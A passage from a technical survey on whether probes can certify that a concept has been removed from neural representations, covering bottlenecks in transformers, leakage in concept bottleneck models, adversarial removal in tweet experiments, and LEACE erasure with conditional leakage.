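The inequality can fail for V-information when the probes cannot compute *t*, the processing that the later layers do. If a class of probes contains *g*(*t*(*x*)) whenever it contains *g*, then a probe on the original activations can give the same output as any probe on the processed ones, so processing cannot increase V-information. Linear probes meet this condition if *t* is linear, but not if *t* contains a ReLU, because a weighted sum of ReLU outputs is not a weighted sum of the inputs.

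The inequality may not hold even if everything after the audited layer is a linear classifier. Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether such a classifier's decisions can reveal a concept that linear probes cannot find in its input. They studied log-linear models, which are logistic regression for two labels and its extension, softmax classification, for three or more.

#### Two output labels

Ravfogel and colleagues prove a limit on how much a yes-or-no classifier's answer can leak about the concept, but only for a restricted family of probes. Each probe in the family draws a straight boundary and gives the concept a probability of δ on one side and 1 − δ on the other, with δ fixed in advance. If each of these probes extracts less than ε bits about the concept from the representation, each also extracts less than ε bits from the classifier's answer.

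The proof works because this family of probes can imitate the later processing. A linear classifier's yes-or-no answer shows only which side of a boundary an input lies on. A restricted probe that reads that answer can only assign δ to one side and 1 − δ to the other, which a restricted probe on the original representation could have done directly.

Ordinary logistic probes do not have this guarantee. In the earlier example, the concept is whether the activations *a* and *b* match. A linear classifier that answers yes when *a* + *b* is greater than 1 does so only for (+1, +1). The activations therefore always match when it answers yes, and match a third of the time when it answers no. A logistic probe can extract 0.31 bits about the concept from that answer, but none from the activations themselves. The restricted probes avoid this problem because they can draw the same boundary and so find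 the concept in the activations too. With δ fixed, their loss depends only on how often they are right, so the theorem is effectively about accuracy.

#### Four output labels

With more than two labels, a linear classifier can recover the concept completely. A softmax classifier computes one weighted sum per label, and the label with the highest score wins. For the four-quadrant arrangement that *a* and *b* form, Ravfogel and colleagues construct one whose four labels have the scores *a* + *b*, −*a* + *b*, −*a* − *b* and *a* − *b*:

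| (*a*, *b*) | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Label 4 | Winner | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| (−1, +1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | No |
| (−1, −1) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| (+1, −1) | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | No |

Every score averages zero over the matching points and zero over the others, so a logistic probe on the four scores would still fail to detect a match. But the label with the largest score identifies the quadrant, and labels 1 and 3 always mean a match, so picking the largest score, which is a nonlinear step, is enough to recover the full bit. Multiplying all the scores by a larger constant α raises the probability that softmax gives this label, from 78% at α = 1 to 99.5% at α = 3.

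Ravfogel and colleagues extend the result to any number of regions with flat boundaries, provided the concept has a single value within each region. This matters for language models, whose last step is a softmax over tens of thousands of tokens. Earlier researchers had argued that because this output layer is linear, it could not recover a linearly erased concept. That is true of the scores the layer computes, but the choice of a token from those scores can still recover the concept.

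The experiments on biographies fit this pattern. Classifiers with two labels leaked little information about gender, while those with four to eight leaked almost all of it. Ravfogel and colleagues had erased gender with a method that trains a log-linear gender classifier against a projection that deletes the directions the classifier relies on. Two-label classifiers trained to reveal gender still leaked more than ordinary profession classifiers, which suggests that the erasure did not carry over perfectly to held-out biographies. A network can learn to use the leak if its training rewards doing so, but a classifier trained on an unrelated task may never learn to.

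### Which activations form a bottleneck

The data processing inequality applies only if every path from the input to the output passes through *X*. In a transformer, most places where auditors put probes do not meet this requirement.

A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, and every layer updates these vectors by adding to them. Researchers call them the residual stream. Information moves between positions through attention. The vector at position *p* produces a query, and every position *j* up to *p* produces a key and a value. The layer compares the query with each key to get weights α that sum to one, then adds the weighted values to the vector at *p*. For a single attention head,

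$$\hat h_p = h_p + \sum_{j \le p} \alpha_{pj}\, v_j$$

A small feedforward network then processes each position separately and adds its own output.

Suppose an auditor probes the last token at layer 10 and finds no trace of a concept, even with a probe of unlimited capacity. The concept may still be encoded at the third token, where the relevant word occurred, and attention at layer 11 can copy it to the last position. The model's behaviour can then persist without violating the inequality, because the audited vector was not a bottleneck. Duan's safety probes, for example, read only the last token of each prompt. The output of one layer's feedforward network is not a bottleneck either, since the residual stream carries the old vector past it unchanged.

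The residual vectors at all positions of one layer together form a full cut. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that the next-token probabilities depend only on these vectors, whichever layer is chosen. The proof works layer by layer, since each layer computes its output from the vectors it receives and fixed weights. They tested the result by transferring residual vectors between runs on different tasks in six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. The patched and original output distributions were identical at every layer.

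Language models usually cache the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Qasim and colleagues show that this cache adds no information to the residual vectors, because software can recompute it from them. Their six models generated the same 30 tokens with and without it. But for an auditor who examines only the newest position, the cache is a bypass, because it supplies information from all the earlier positions. When a model writes a long answer, the full cut for each new token also includes the positions of the tokens it has already written.

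A full cut is large. A 100-token prompt in Llama-3-8B has 409,600 activations per layer, far too many to train a probe on with most labelled datasets. Probing each position separately reduces the number of inputs, but it can miss a concept completely. For example, if the concept is whether activation *a* at one position matches activation *b* at another, neither position alone has any information about it. No probe could find the concept at either position, although the two together determine it.

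The final layer is an exception because the next token depends only on the vector at the last position. That vector is a bottleneck, so persisting behaviour proves that it contains information about the concept. A linear probe can still fail there because the softmax that follows is nonlinear.

### Bottlenecks made of named concepts

Some networks have a bottleneck by design. A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of named concepts, such as "curved beak" or "red wing" for a photograph of a bird, and then predicts a label, such as the species, from the scores. The scores are meant to let people see which concepts led to a prediction and correct any that are wrong. The label predictor has no other input, so the data processing inequality applies to the scores. But each score is a real number and can carry information beyond the concept it is named after.

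Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used handwritten digits to show that concept scores can carry information that the concept labels don't. They trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data that contained no 4s or 5s. A second network then predicted from the two scores whether each digit was odd or even. The true concept labels were "no" for every image, so they could not support better than 50% accuracy. The second network reached 69%, which implies that the scores contained at least 0.11 bits about parity, although the first network had not been trained on parity. A digit's score for "is a 4" depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, and that distance varies with the digit's shape.

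Training the two parts together makes the effect much stronger. In another experiment, the label was whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, and the bottleneck had scores for only two of them. The true values of those two allow an AUROC of at most 0.875, because the label depends on the third when only one of them is positive. The model reached 0.999. Each of its two scores also predicted whether the third quantity was positive, with an AUROC of about 0.75.

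Leakage has a natural definition in terms of mutual information. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare what a predicted score *ĉ* reveals about the label *y* with what the true concept *c* reveals:

$$\text{leakage} = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c; y) - I(c; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

The accuracy of the concept scores does not reveal this difference. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, giving the concepts a tenth as much weight in one model's training as in the other's. Both models predicted the concepts and the labels with 100% accuracy. When the scores were replaced with the true concept values, the model with the higher weight did as well as a label predictor trained on true values, but the other fell 67 percentage points short. Its label predictor had learned to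 use information in the scores besides the concepts.

#### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, traced leakage on a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Given only the annotators' 112 concept labels for each photograph, their best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time. A concept bottleneck model trained on those labels reached 58.2%, and a related design, the concept embedding model, reached 67.5%. The labels are noisy because each photograph had only one annotator, so 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, but the gap is still too large to attribute to the concepts without further evidence.

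Saralajew and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to predict the species from each model's concept scores:

| | Concept bottleneck model | Concept embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own accuracy | 58.2% | 67.5% |
| Linear classifier on its concept scores | 57.2% | 52.2% |
| The same, with scores rounded to yes or no | 52.1% | 38.8% |

The bottleneck model's scores account for nearly all of its accuracy, so its extra information is in the scores. The embedding model's scores leave 15 points of its accuracy unexplained. That model represents each concept as a vector, and its label predictor takes these vectors as input, while a user sees only the scores. A linear classifier on the vectors reached 68.6%. Someone who audited this model's scores would not be examining what the model uses to predict the label.

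Researchers have also measured reliance on a proxy in the bird models. Many studies give every photograph of a species the same concept labels, so a network can get "striped tail" right by recognising the species from its head. Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes each score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so they could see which part of the image determined the score. For concepts about the head, the patch was near the correct part in 80% of cases. For concepts about the body, it was near the correct part in only 18% of cases and was mostly on the head instead. Training on labels for individual photographs narrowed the gap, to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

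Saralajew and colleagues confirmed this by blurring the part of each photograph that a concept referred to. The score fell by 0.755 for head concepts but only 0.135 for the others, on a scale from −1 to 1. The scores contained information about tails and wings, in that they predicted the labels, but the network computed them mostly from other parts of the photographs.

#### When leakage helps

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because a list of concepts is rarely complete enough to determine the label. It compares two models that scored only 22 concepts in the bird photographs. One identified 47.6% of species using those scores alone. The other could also use 500 activations with no assigned meaning, and it identified 73.3% while scoring the concepts almost as well.

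The larger model used its concepts to predict species. Its training penalized wrong species predictions when the true concept values replaced the scores. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five activations that the larger and smaller models weighted most heavily for each species, and the two models shared an average of 4.3. Two copies of the smaller model trained from different random starts shared 4.5, whereas a larger model trained without the penalty shared only 2.0.

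These results support using leakage to make a model accurate and correctable, but they do not help an auditor certify that a concept is absent. The 500 unnamed activations could hold almost anything, and the auditor could not detect it from the 22 scores.

### Placing a concept in a known direction

The penalty in Espinosa Zarlenga's models encourages a network to keep each concept where a person can change it. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, pursue the same aim by choosing a concept's location before training. If that location is a true bottleneck and the concept is stored in only one part of it, removing that part should remove the behaviour.

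They tested this on small networks that compress a colour, given as its amounts of red, green and blue, into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it. The network scales these numbers so that the vector always has length one. Training penalises reconstruction errors and discourages different colours from crowding together. For a few examples labelled "red", it adds a third penalty:

$$1 - \hat z \cdot v$$

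Here *ẑ* is the compressed vector and *v* is the direction reserved for red. The penalty is zero when the two coincide. About 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 in training were enough, even though the labels were deliberately noisy. Unlabelled colours could end up anywhere the other penalties allowed.

Fraser and Wielopolski tried two ways of removing red from the trained networks. Suppression subtracts the part of each vector that points in the red direction, while the network runs. Ablation permanently sets to zero the weights that write to the red dimension or read from it. They measured the effect as the mean squared error of the reconstructed colour, which was 0.00 for all the colours listed before any removal:

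| | Red | Cyan | Lime, purple, black, grey and white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ablation | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Ablation, with the dimension reserved for red | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The expected error is 0.25 if the network replaces pure red with middle grey and 0.33 if it replaces it with a random colour, so both methods removed the behaviour almost completely. Ablation also destroyed cyan, the opposite of red, because nothing had stopped the network from using the same dimension for both. To prevent this, Fraser and Wielopolski trained more networks with an added penalty that first pushed every colour out of the red dimension and later let red back in.

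The table describes the most selective of the best networks from 60 training runs for each design. Suppression was consistently selective across runs, but ablation varied considerably. The networks are tiny, and every path from input to output passes through the four or five numbers in the bottleneck. In a transformer, an anchored concept at one position could reach the output by the bypass paths described above. Later layers can also partly compensate for a deleted component, an effect called self-repair.

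Even in these networks, suppressing the behaviour does not erase the information. Subtracting the red part of a vector shortens it, so pure red ends up near length zero, while a colour at right angles to red keeps a length of one. A nonlinear probe that computed the length could still pick out the red inputs, even though the decoder can no longer reconstruct them. Fraser and Wielopolski raise a similar concern that, after ablation, unusually small values just before the scaling step might reveal which inputs contained the removed colour.

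## Experiments that train an encoder to hide an attribute

Adversarial removal penalises an encoder whenever an adversary trained alongside it can predict an attribute from the encoder's output. The encoder is also trained to support a task, such as classifying a tweet's sentiment.

### The gradient-reversal layer

The encoder feeds both the task classifier and the adversary. If *L*_task and *L*_adv are their cross-entropy losses, the three parts of the network minimise different quantities:

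- The task classifier minimises *L*_task.
- The adversary minimises *L*_adv.
- The encoder minimises *L*_task − λ*L*_adv.

The weight λ sets the trade-off between the encoder's task performance and raising the adversary's loss. At λ = 0 the adversary still learns, but its loss doesn't affect the encoder's training. If λ is too large, the encoder may never learn the task.

Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced a simple way to train all three parts together in 2015, originally to make data from different sources look alike to a network. They placed a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. When the network processes an input, this layer passes the representation on unchanged. During learning, error signals travel backwards through the network and tell each weight how to change, and the layer multiplies the signals that pass through it by −λ. *Mitigating Demographic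 Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) writes the two rules as

$$g(h) = h, \qquad \frac{\partial g}{\partial h} = -\lambda I$$

The ordinary training signal updates the adversary's weights to improve its predictions. The reversed signal updates the encoder's weights to make those predictions worse. Developers still use this method. For example, the hiring model in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) learns to score candidates while its encoder is trained to make a gender classifier perform worse.

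A high adversary loss proves that the attribute has gone only if the adversary is as good as any predictor could be. For a representation *X* and attribute *Z*, the best possible predictor has a loss of *H*(*Z* | *X*), so a real adversary satisfies

$$L_{\text{adv}} \ge H(Z \mid X)$$

Training raises the adversary's loss. To guarantee that the attribute is removed, *RESFL* (2025) assumes an adversary that can represent any function and always reaches its optimum, which makes this loss equal to the conditional entropy *H*(*Z* | *X*). Without that assumption, the loss can rise to the level of guessing while *H*(*Z* | *X*) stays low.

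### Hiding race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg measured how misleading an adversary's score can be. They used two tasks. One was to decide whether a tweet was positive or negative, with labels taken from emojis that they then deleted. The other was to decide whether a tweet had mentioned another user, with the names deleted. The race labels came from a collection in which race was inferred from an author's location and choice of words, so they largely reflect dialect. The age and gender labels came from human annotators, who had looked up 436 Twitter users.

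Each dataset had about 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for development. The task labels and the attributes were evenly split, and neither helped predict the other, so chance accuracy was 50%. The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and outputs a final vector. The adversary had one hidden layer of 300 units. The fresh probe, which Elazar and Goldberg call the attacker, had the adversary's architecture and was trained on the same tweets.

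For race under the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy soon dropped to about 50% and fluctuated there. The encoder that gave the earlier scores of 49.0% for the adversary and 56.0% for the attacker had made 50 passes through the data. On 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, the attacker did better still, at 59.7%. The other combinations gave similar results, with the adversary always within four points of 50%:

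| Task and hidden attribute | Attacker, no adversarial training | Attacker, one adversary | Attacker, best stronger set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 54.8% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | not given |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 54.1% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 53.2% |

Adversarial training therefore removed part of the signal, and task accuracy fell by at most 2.7 points. The adversary could have scored 56% with different weights, but training either did not find those weights or did not keep them, so the gap between the adversary and the attacker cannot come from a difference in capacity. It also cannot come from an encoding that linear probes miss, because both classifiers were nonlinear.

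To strengthen the adversary, Elazar and Goldberg enlarged its hidden layer to as many as 8,000 units, varied λ from 0.5 to 5, and trained several adversaries at once from different random starts. Five adversaries gave the best results for race and gender. Setting λ to 5 gave the best result for age but cut accuracy on the mention task from 74.7% to 69.0%. For race, every larger adversary left slightly more leakage than the original one, and setting λ to 5 stopped the network from learning sentiment. The network also failed to learn its main task with ten adversaries.

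Elazar and Goldberg ruled out the possible explanation that the encoder had overfit, hiding race in its training tweets but not in new ones. They trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%. The attackers' accuracy was between 58% and 64%, so the encoder had not hidden the attributes even in its training tweets.

They also looked for the source of the leak by combining parts of two encoders, one trained without an adversary (leaky) and one trained against five (guarded). The attacker reached 59.3% accuracy with the leaky encoder's word vectors and the guarded encoder's LSTM, and 67.8% with the opposite combination, so most of the leakage came from how the LSTM combined words. Rare words also contributed. Tweets that at least nine of ten attackers classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers split evenly, perhaps because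 the encoder had seen those words too seldom to adjust their vectors.

### How an adversary can stay at chance

The encoder is trained to increase the adversary's loss, which is higher when the adversary is confidently wrong than when it guesses. The encoder can therefore do well by reversing how it encodes the attribute instead of removing it.

A network with two weights shows how this can go on indefinitely. Let the attribute *z* be +1 or −1, and let the encoder represent it by one activation, *uz*. The adversary multiplies this by its own weight *w* and answers +1 if the result is positive. It is right about every example if *u* and *w* have the same sign and wrong about every example if they have opposite signs. With very small training steps, the weights change at the rates

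$$\frac{dw}{dt} = s\,u, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = -\lambda\, s\, w$$

where *s* is the probability that the adversary currently gives to the wrong answer. Under these rates λ*w*² + *u*² stays constant, so the two weights circle around zero without ever settling there. The adversary learns the current code, the encoder reverses it, and the adversary has to learn it again.

If the weights are small, the adversary is right about half the time over a full cycle. But *u* is exactly zero at only two instants in each cycle, and a fresh probe trained on the frozen encoder at almost any other moment would be 100% accurate. In a real representation, the adversary could use some activations correctly and others incorrectly, which would keep its accuracy near 50% instead of letting it swing between extremes. With larger training steps, the toy network's weights also spiral outwards, and a larger λ makes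 this instability worse.

Elazar and Goldberg did not test this explanation directly, though their attacker is in effect an adversary trained against an encoder that no longer changes. They tried resetting the adversary's weights at intervals and training it alone before letting it influence the encoder, but neither helped. A head start would help only until the encoder began to change. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses an adversary with a learning rate five times the encoder's, which should help it keep up. *BLIND* (2022) reports that adversarial training was too unstable to be practical.

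The adversary's loss can be as misleading as its accuracy. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained a network to predict the ages of mice from gene activity while hiding other attributes of the samples. The adversary's loss rose and then levelled off, as it should if the encoder were succeeding, but a classifier trained afterwards could still recover the attributes.

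### Whether the leakage carries over to other data

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, with Elazar among the co-authors, asked whether the leakage mattered beyond the original tweets. They repeated the gender and age experiments and set aside test tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data. They then applied the same attackers, without retraining, to other collections:

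| Test data | Gender, no adversary | Gender, adversary | Age, no adversary | Age, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection, new authors | 56.8% | 53.7% | 67.9% | 53.5% |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | 50.9% | 52.6% | – | – |
| Another set of labelled tweets | 51.6% | 50.7% | – | – |
| Blogs | 50.9% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 55.1% |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4% | 49.3% | 51.0% | 50.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% | 50.2% |

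The attackers' accuracy was close to chance on text from outside the original collection, except for age in blogs. This was true even for encoders trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had relied on patterns specific to one sample, which would not bias the network's decisions on new text.

The reply by Barrett and colleagues weakens the evidence on gender and age. The original data had only 436 authors, so an attacker could score above chance partly by recognising individual writers' habits. But in the transfer test, an attacker fitted to tweets may fail on hotel reviews only because the encoder represents gender differently there. Training a new attacker on the reviews would distinguish this from a true absence of information, but Barrett and colleagues do not report doing so. They also did not re-examine race, for which the original leakage was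 largest.

The adversary's score is still not trustworthy, because an attacker trained on the same tweets and the same encoder detected a signal that the adversary missed. Barrett and colleagues describe their results as separate from the claim that adversarial training sometimes fails to remove an attribute.

### When the attribute correlates with the task

In the balanced tweets, knowing the sentiment did not help to guess the author's race, but real data are rarely balanced this way. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that when the task and the attribute are correlated, trying to remove the attribute can delete features of the task, because a probe for the attribute will also learn those features even if it doesn't need them.

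Suppose a representation has one feature *m* for the task and another, *p*, for the attribute, and that the sign of each gives its label:

| Task label | Attribute | (*m*, *p*) | *m* + *p* | After deleting the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 0) |
| − | + | (−1, 3) | 2 | (−2, 2) |
| − | − | (−1, −1) | −2 | (0, 0) |
| + | − | (1, −3) | −2 | (2, −2) |

A probe could identify the attribute perfectly from *p* alone, but the nearest points would then lie only 1 unit from its boundary. The sum *m* + *p* also gives perfect accuracy, and every point lies 1.41 units from that boundary. A classifier that maximises the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest points, will therefore use the sum and give the task feature as much weight as the attribute. A logistic probe approaches the same solution if trained long enough without a penalty on its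 weights.

The last column shows the effect of deleting the direction the probe found. Two of the four points lose their task feature completely, and the other two still reveal the attribute. Task and attribute are uncorrelated across the four points, but their agreement on the two points nearest the boundary is enough to cause this. Kumar and colleagues prove the general result from a similar condition.

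They prove a related result for adversarial removal, in a simplified network with a frozen encoder followed by a trainable linear layer. One setting of that layer removes the attribute. Another keeps some of it and separates the task labels by a wider margin, but the adversary's accuracy is exactly the same under both. Training favours the second setting because the attribute's features help with the task.

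#### Measuring use instead of leakage

To see whether real networks behave this way, Kumar and colleagues needed a behavioural measure. They looked at minority examples, in which the usual correlation between task and attribute is reversed, and compared the network's accuracy on them with that of a clean classifier, trained on data where the attribute never varied:

$$\psi = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on minority examples}}{\text{clean classifier's accuracy on them}}\,\right|$$

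If the clean classifier gets 80% of these examples right and the network gets 60%, the score is 0.25. A network that does not use the attribute should score about zero.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on three real tasks. Two were similar to Elazar and Goldberg's: detecting mentions while hiding gender, and judging sentiment while hiding race. The third was deciding whether one sentence contradicts another while hiding the presence of negation words such as "never", which are common in contradictions. They also built an artificial task, spotting number words while hiding sentence length. For each task, they varied how well the task label and the hidden attribute predicted each other, from 50% (no correlation) to 99%.

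On the contradiction task, adversarial training reduced the network's reliance on negation but left it well above zero. On the two Twitter tasks, it made no significant difference. On the artificial task, the adversarially trained network used sentence length, while the ordinarily trained one did not. Adversarial training also made a clean contradiction classifier rely more on negation.

They also tested null-space projection, which trains a linear probe, deletes its direction from the representation and repeats. Applied to clean classifiers, which had no dependence to remove, it eventually reduced accuracy on the artificial task to 50% at every level of correlation. On the contradiction task, it did so at every level except zero correlation. Stopping early was no remedy. With an 80% correlation on the artificial task, accuracy began to fall at a point where changing a sentence's length already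 moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the procedure started. (This is also a problem for amnesic probing, which treats a fall in task accuracy after removal as evidence that the network used the concept.)

The proofs assume neatly separated features and linear classifiers, but the failures also occurred in experiments without those assumptions. These failures affect how to interpret a probe's score. If the task label predicts the attribute 80% of the time, a probe can reach 80% accuracy on a representation that contains only the task. In that case 50% is the wrong target, and 80% does not show that the attribute's own features have been removed. Kumar and colleagues also object that Elazar and Goldberg counted any leakage as a failure, although a classifier may ignore information in its representation. The tweet experiments did not measure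 whether the sentiment classifier used race.

#### The price of reaching chance

Hiding a correlated attribute completely has a cost that no training method can avoid. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, set out the argument for two groups in which a share π₀ and a share π₁ of people have a positive label. If the representation is independent of group, any classifier that reads it must answer "positive" at the same rate *q* in both. Its error rate in each group is at least the distance between *q* and that group's true share, so

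$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |q - \pi_0| + |q - \pi_1| \ge |\pi_0 - \pi_1|$$

Parikh and colleagues tested this on Dutch census data, after deleting examples so that 20% of women and 62% of men in the training set had high-level occupations. With that gap, if the two groups' representations matched exactly, the error rates for women and men would add up to at least 42 percentage points. Their strongest method for matching the representations lowered the best probe's AUROC for sex from 0.77 to 0.52, close to chance. The network's AUROC for occupation fell from 0.90 to 0.71.

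That near-chance score hid conditional leakage. Among people with the same occupation label, the best probe's AUROC for sex was 0.79, slightly higher than the 0.77 before the removal. Each group's overall distribution is a mixture of its positive and negative cases:

$$p(x \mid a) = \pi_a\, p(x \mid y{=}1, a) + (1 - \pi_a)\, p(x \mid y{=}0, a)$$

If two groups have the same overall distribution of representations but different proportions of each occupation, their distributions within occupations must differ, unless the representation carries no information about occupation. A probe trained on everyone together can therefore fail because training the encoder has introduced differences within occupations that cancel out overall.

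### Gradient reversal in larger networks

Larger encoders have not made gradient reversal reliable. Parikh and colleagues used it to hide patients' sex in networks that diagnose disease from chest X-rays, with eight adversary strengths and five training runs. Fresh probes still detected sex with an AUROC of about 0.95, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for networks trained without an adversary. Using several adversaries lowered the AUROC for sex to between 0.52 and 0.77 in three trial settings, but the AUROC for diagnosis also fell, from 0.84 to between 0.81 and 0.83. In some networks, diagnoses differed little between men and women even though probes could easily detect sex. The difference was small partly because diagnosis had become worse.

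The method has worked better on a single vector in a language model. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to summarise hospital stays so that the final layer's vector at the last token of the prompt would not reveal the patient's recorded race. There were five equally common categories, so chance accuracy was 20%. Newly trained probes scored 20.3% (linear) and 20.6% (nonlinear), although the adversary used during training was only linear. They chose this version of the model by testing saved checkpoints with new probes, rather than relying on the adversary's score.

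The success was modest, because the probes could recover little of the attribute even without an adversary, scoring 23.0% and 21.9% after 2,000 training steps. It may also have been temporary, since the chosen version came from step 1,200 and both probes were back at about 23% by step 2,000, though the confidence intervals overlap. Raising λ to 0.5 did not lower the final leakage, and it halved the score for how closely the summaries overlapped with doctors' summaries.

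Race also remained readable elsewhere in the chosen model. When Liu and colleagues averaged the final layer's vectors over all the prompt's tokens, a linear probe scored 32% and a nonlinear one 27%. The model also draws on more than the last token's vector when it generates a whole summary, and a classifier that read only the finished summaries identified the patient's race 29.9% of the time, well above chance. A similar classifier scored 29.8% on summaries written by people, so the model's summaries may reveal race only because they include medical details that correlate with it.

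## Experiments that erase an attribute from finished embeddings

A developer can also leave the encoder unchanged and edit the vectors, or embeddings, it has already produced. An eraser such as LEACE applies a fixed formula after the encoder has been trained, so the encoder and an adversary do not keep adapting to each other. An auditor can then train new probes on the edited embeddings to measure what remains. When He and colleagues did this for four image encoders, linear probes recovered almost nothing, but nonlinear probes recovered most of what the encoders had originally represented.

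### Linear and nonlinear probes after LEACE

He and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people with labels for 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". They tested 85 pairs of attributes, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the concept to erase. Four encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE) each turned a photograph into 768 numbers.

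He and colleagues fitted LEACE on one set of people, trained fresh probes as attackers on a second set and scored them on a third. One probe was a logistic regression and the other was a network with two hidden layers. The researchers also ran a common audit, in which a linear probe is trained and scored on the same data used to fit the eraser.

| Probe for the erased attribute | AUROC after LEACE |
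|---|---|
| Linear, on the data used to fit LEACE | exactly 0.5 |
| Linear, on new people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Nonlinear, on new people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

Each range covers the four encoders, and each figure is an average over the 85 pairs. The first row follows from the proof behind LEACE, so it would be the same whatever the encoders had learned.

The second row is slightly above 0.5 because LEACE removes an estimate of the difference between the class means, and the estimate contains sampling error. With *d* dimensions, *n* fitting examples and a share *p* of positives, the squared length of the difference that remains is roughly

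$$\frac{d-1}{n\,p(1-p)}$$

after whitening, however strongly the encoder represented the concept. He and colleagues had roughly 93,000 photographs for each fit, which for a balanced attribute would allow a linear attacker an AUROC of about 0.55 at best. The linear result is therefore about what sampling error alone would produce.

Sampling error cannot explain the third row. The encoders stored these attributes in ways that remain when the class means are equal, and a network with hidden layers of 256 and 64 units was enough to recover them.

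### Leakage among examples with the same task label

The same experiments show that a probe's score can depend on whether the person using it also knows the task label. In the chest X-ray case, where the hospital wants to hide chest tubes, most patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, so anyone who learns the diagnosis can make a good guess about the tube. He and colleagues call this imputation. Conditional leakage is the additional information the vectors reveal about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

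To measure conditional leakage, the researchers gave the attacker the task label as an extra input and computed the AUROC only from pairs of examples with the same label. On CelebA, this conditional AUROC was between 0.860 and 0.900 after LEACE. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original conditional leakage, measured as the AUROC's excess over 0.5.

Conditional leakage can be complete even when no probe of the representation alone could succeed. Let the task label *Y* and the concept *Z* be independent fair coin flips, coded 0 and 1, and let the representation be their exclusive-or:

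$$X' = Y \oplus Z$$

*X*′ is 1 when the labels *Y* and *Z* differ and 0 when they match. It is 1 half the time whatever the value of *Z*, so it is statistically independent of the concept. But someone who knows *Y* can recover *Z* exactly from *X*′, and a later layer of a network could do the same if *Y* reached it by another route.

#### Why global erasure leaves a linear trace

Task and concept were independent in that example. If they are associated, a linear eraser that ignores the task label cannot avoid conditional leakage unless it also destroys the linear signal for the task. This follows from splitting the covariance between representation and concept into a part within task groups and a part between them. Let *q* be the share of examples with *Y* = 1. For each task label *y*, let ρ_y be the share of examples with the concept, μ_y the mean vector, and c_y the covariance between vector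 and concept inside that group. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z) = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

Global erasure, such as LEACE, makes the left side zero. The last term is nonzero if the labels are associated (ρ₁ ≠ ρ₀) and the edited vectors still have different means for the two task labels (μ₁ ≠ μ₀). The first two terms must then cancel it, so the edited vectors still covary with the concept within at least one task group. A linear probe restricted to that group can detect the concept.

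A small example has two activations. The first is 10 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, and the second is 6 for a chest tube and 0 otherwise.

| Collapsed lung | Tube | Share of patients | Activations | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40% | (10, 6) | 4 |
| Yes | No | 10% | (10, 0) | 10 |
| No | Yes | 10% | (0, 6) | −6 |
| No | No | 40% | (0, 0) | 0 |

The mean vector is (8, 6) for patients with a tube and (2, 0) for the others, so the means differ by (6, 6). LEACE deletes that direction, leaving only the first activation minus the second. This difference averages 2 in both groups, so a linear probe for the tube can do no better than guessing. But among patients with a collapsed lung, the value is 4 with a tube and 10 without. Among the others, it is −6 with a tube and 0 without. In the formula, the within-group terms add up to −0.96 and the last term is +0.96.

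Association makes a linear trace unavoidable, but a trace can also remain without association. If the concept lies along different directions in the two task groups, LEACE cannot remove both directions because it makes only one deletion.

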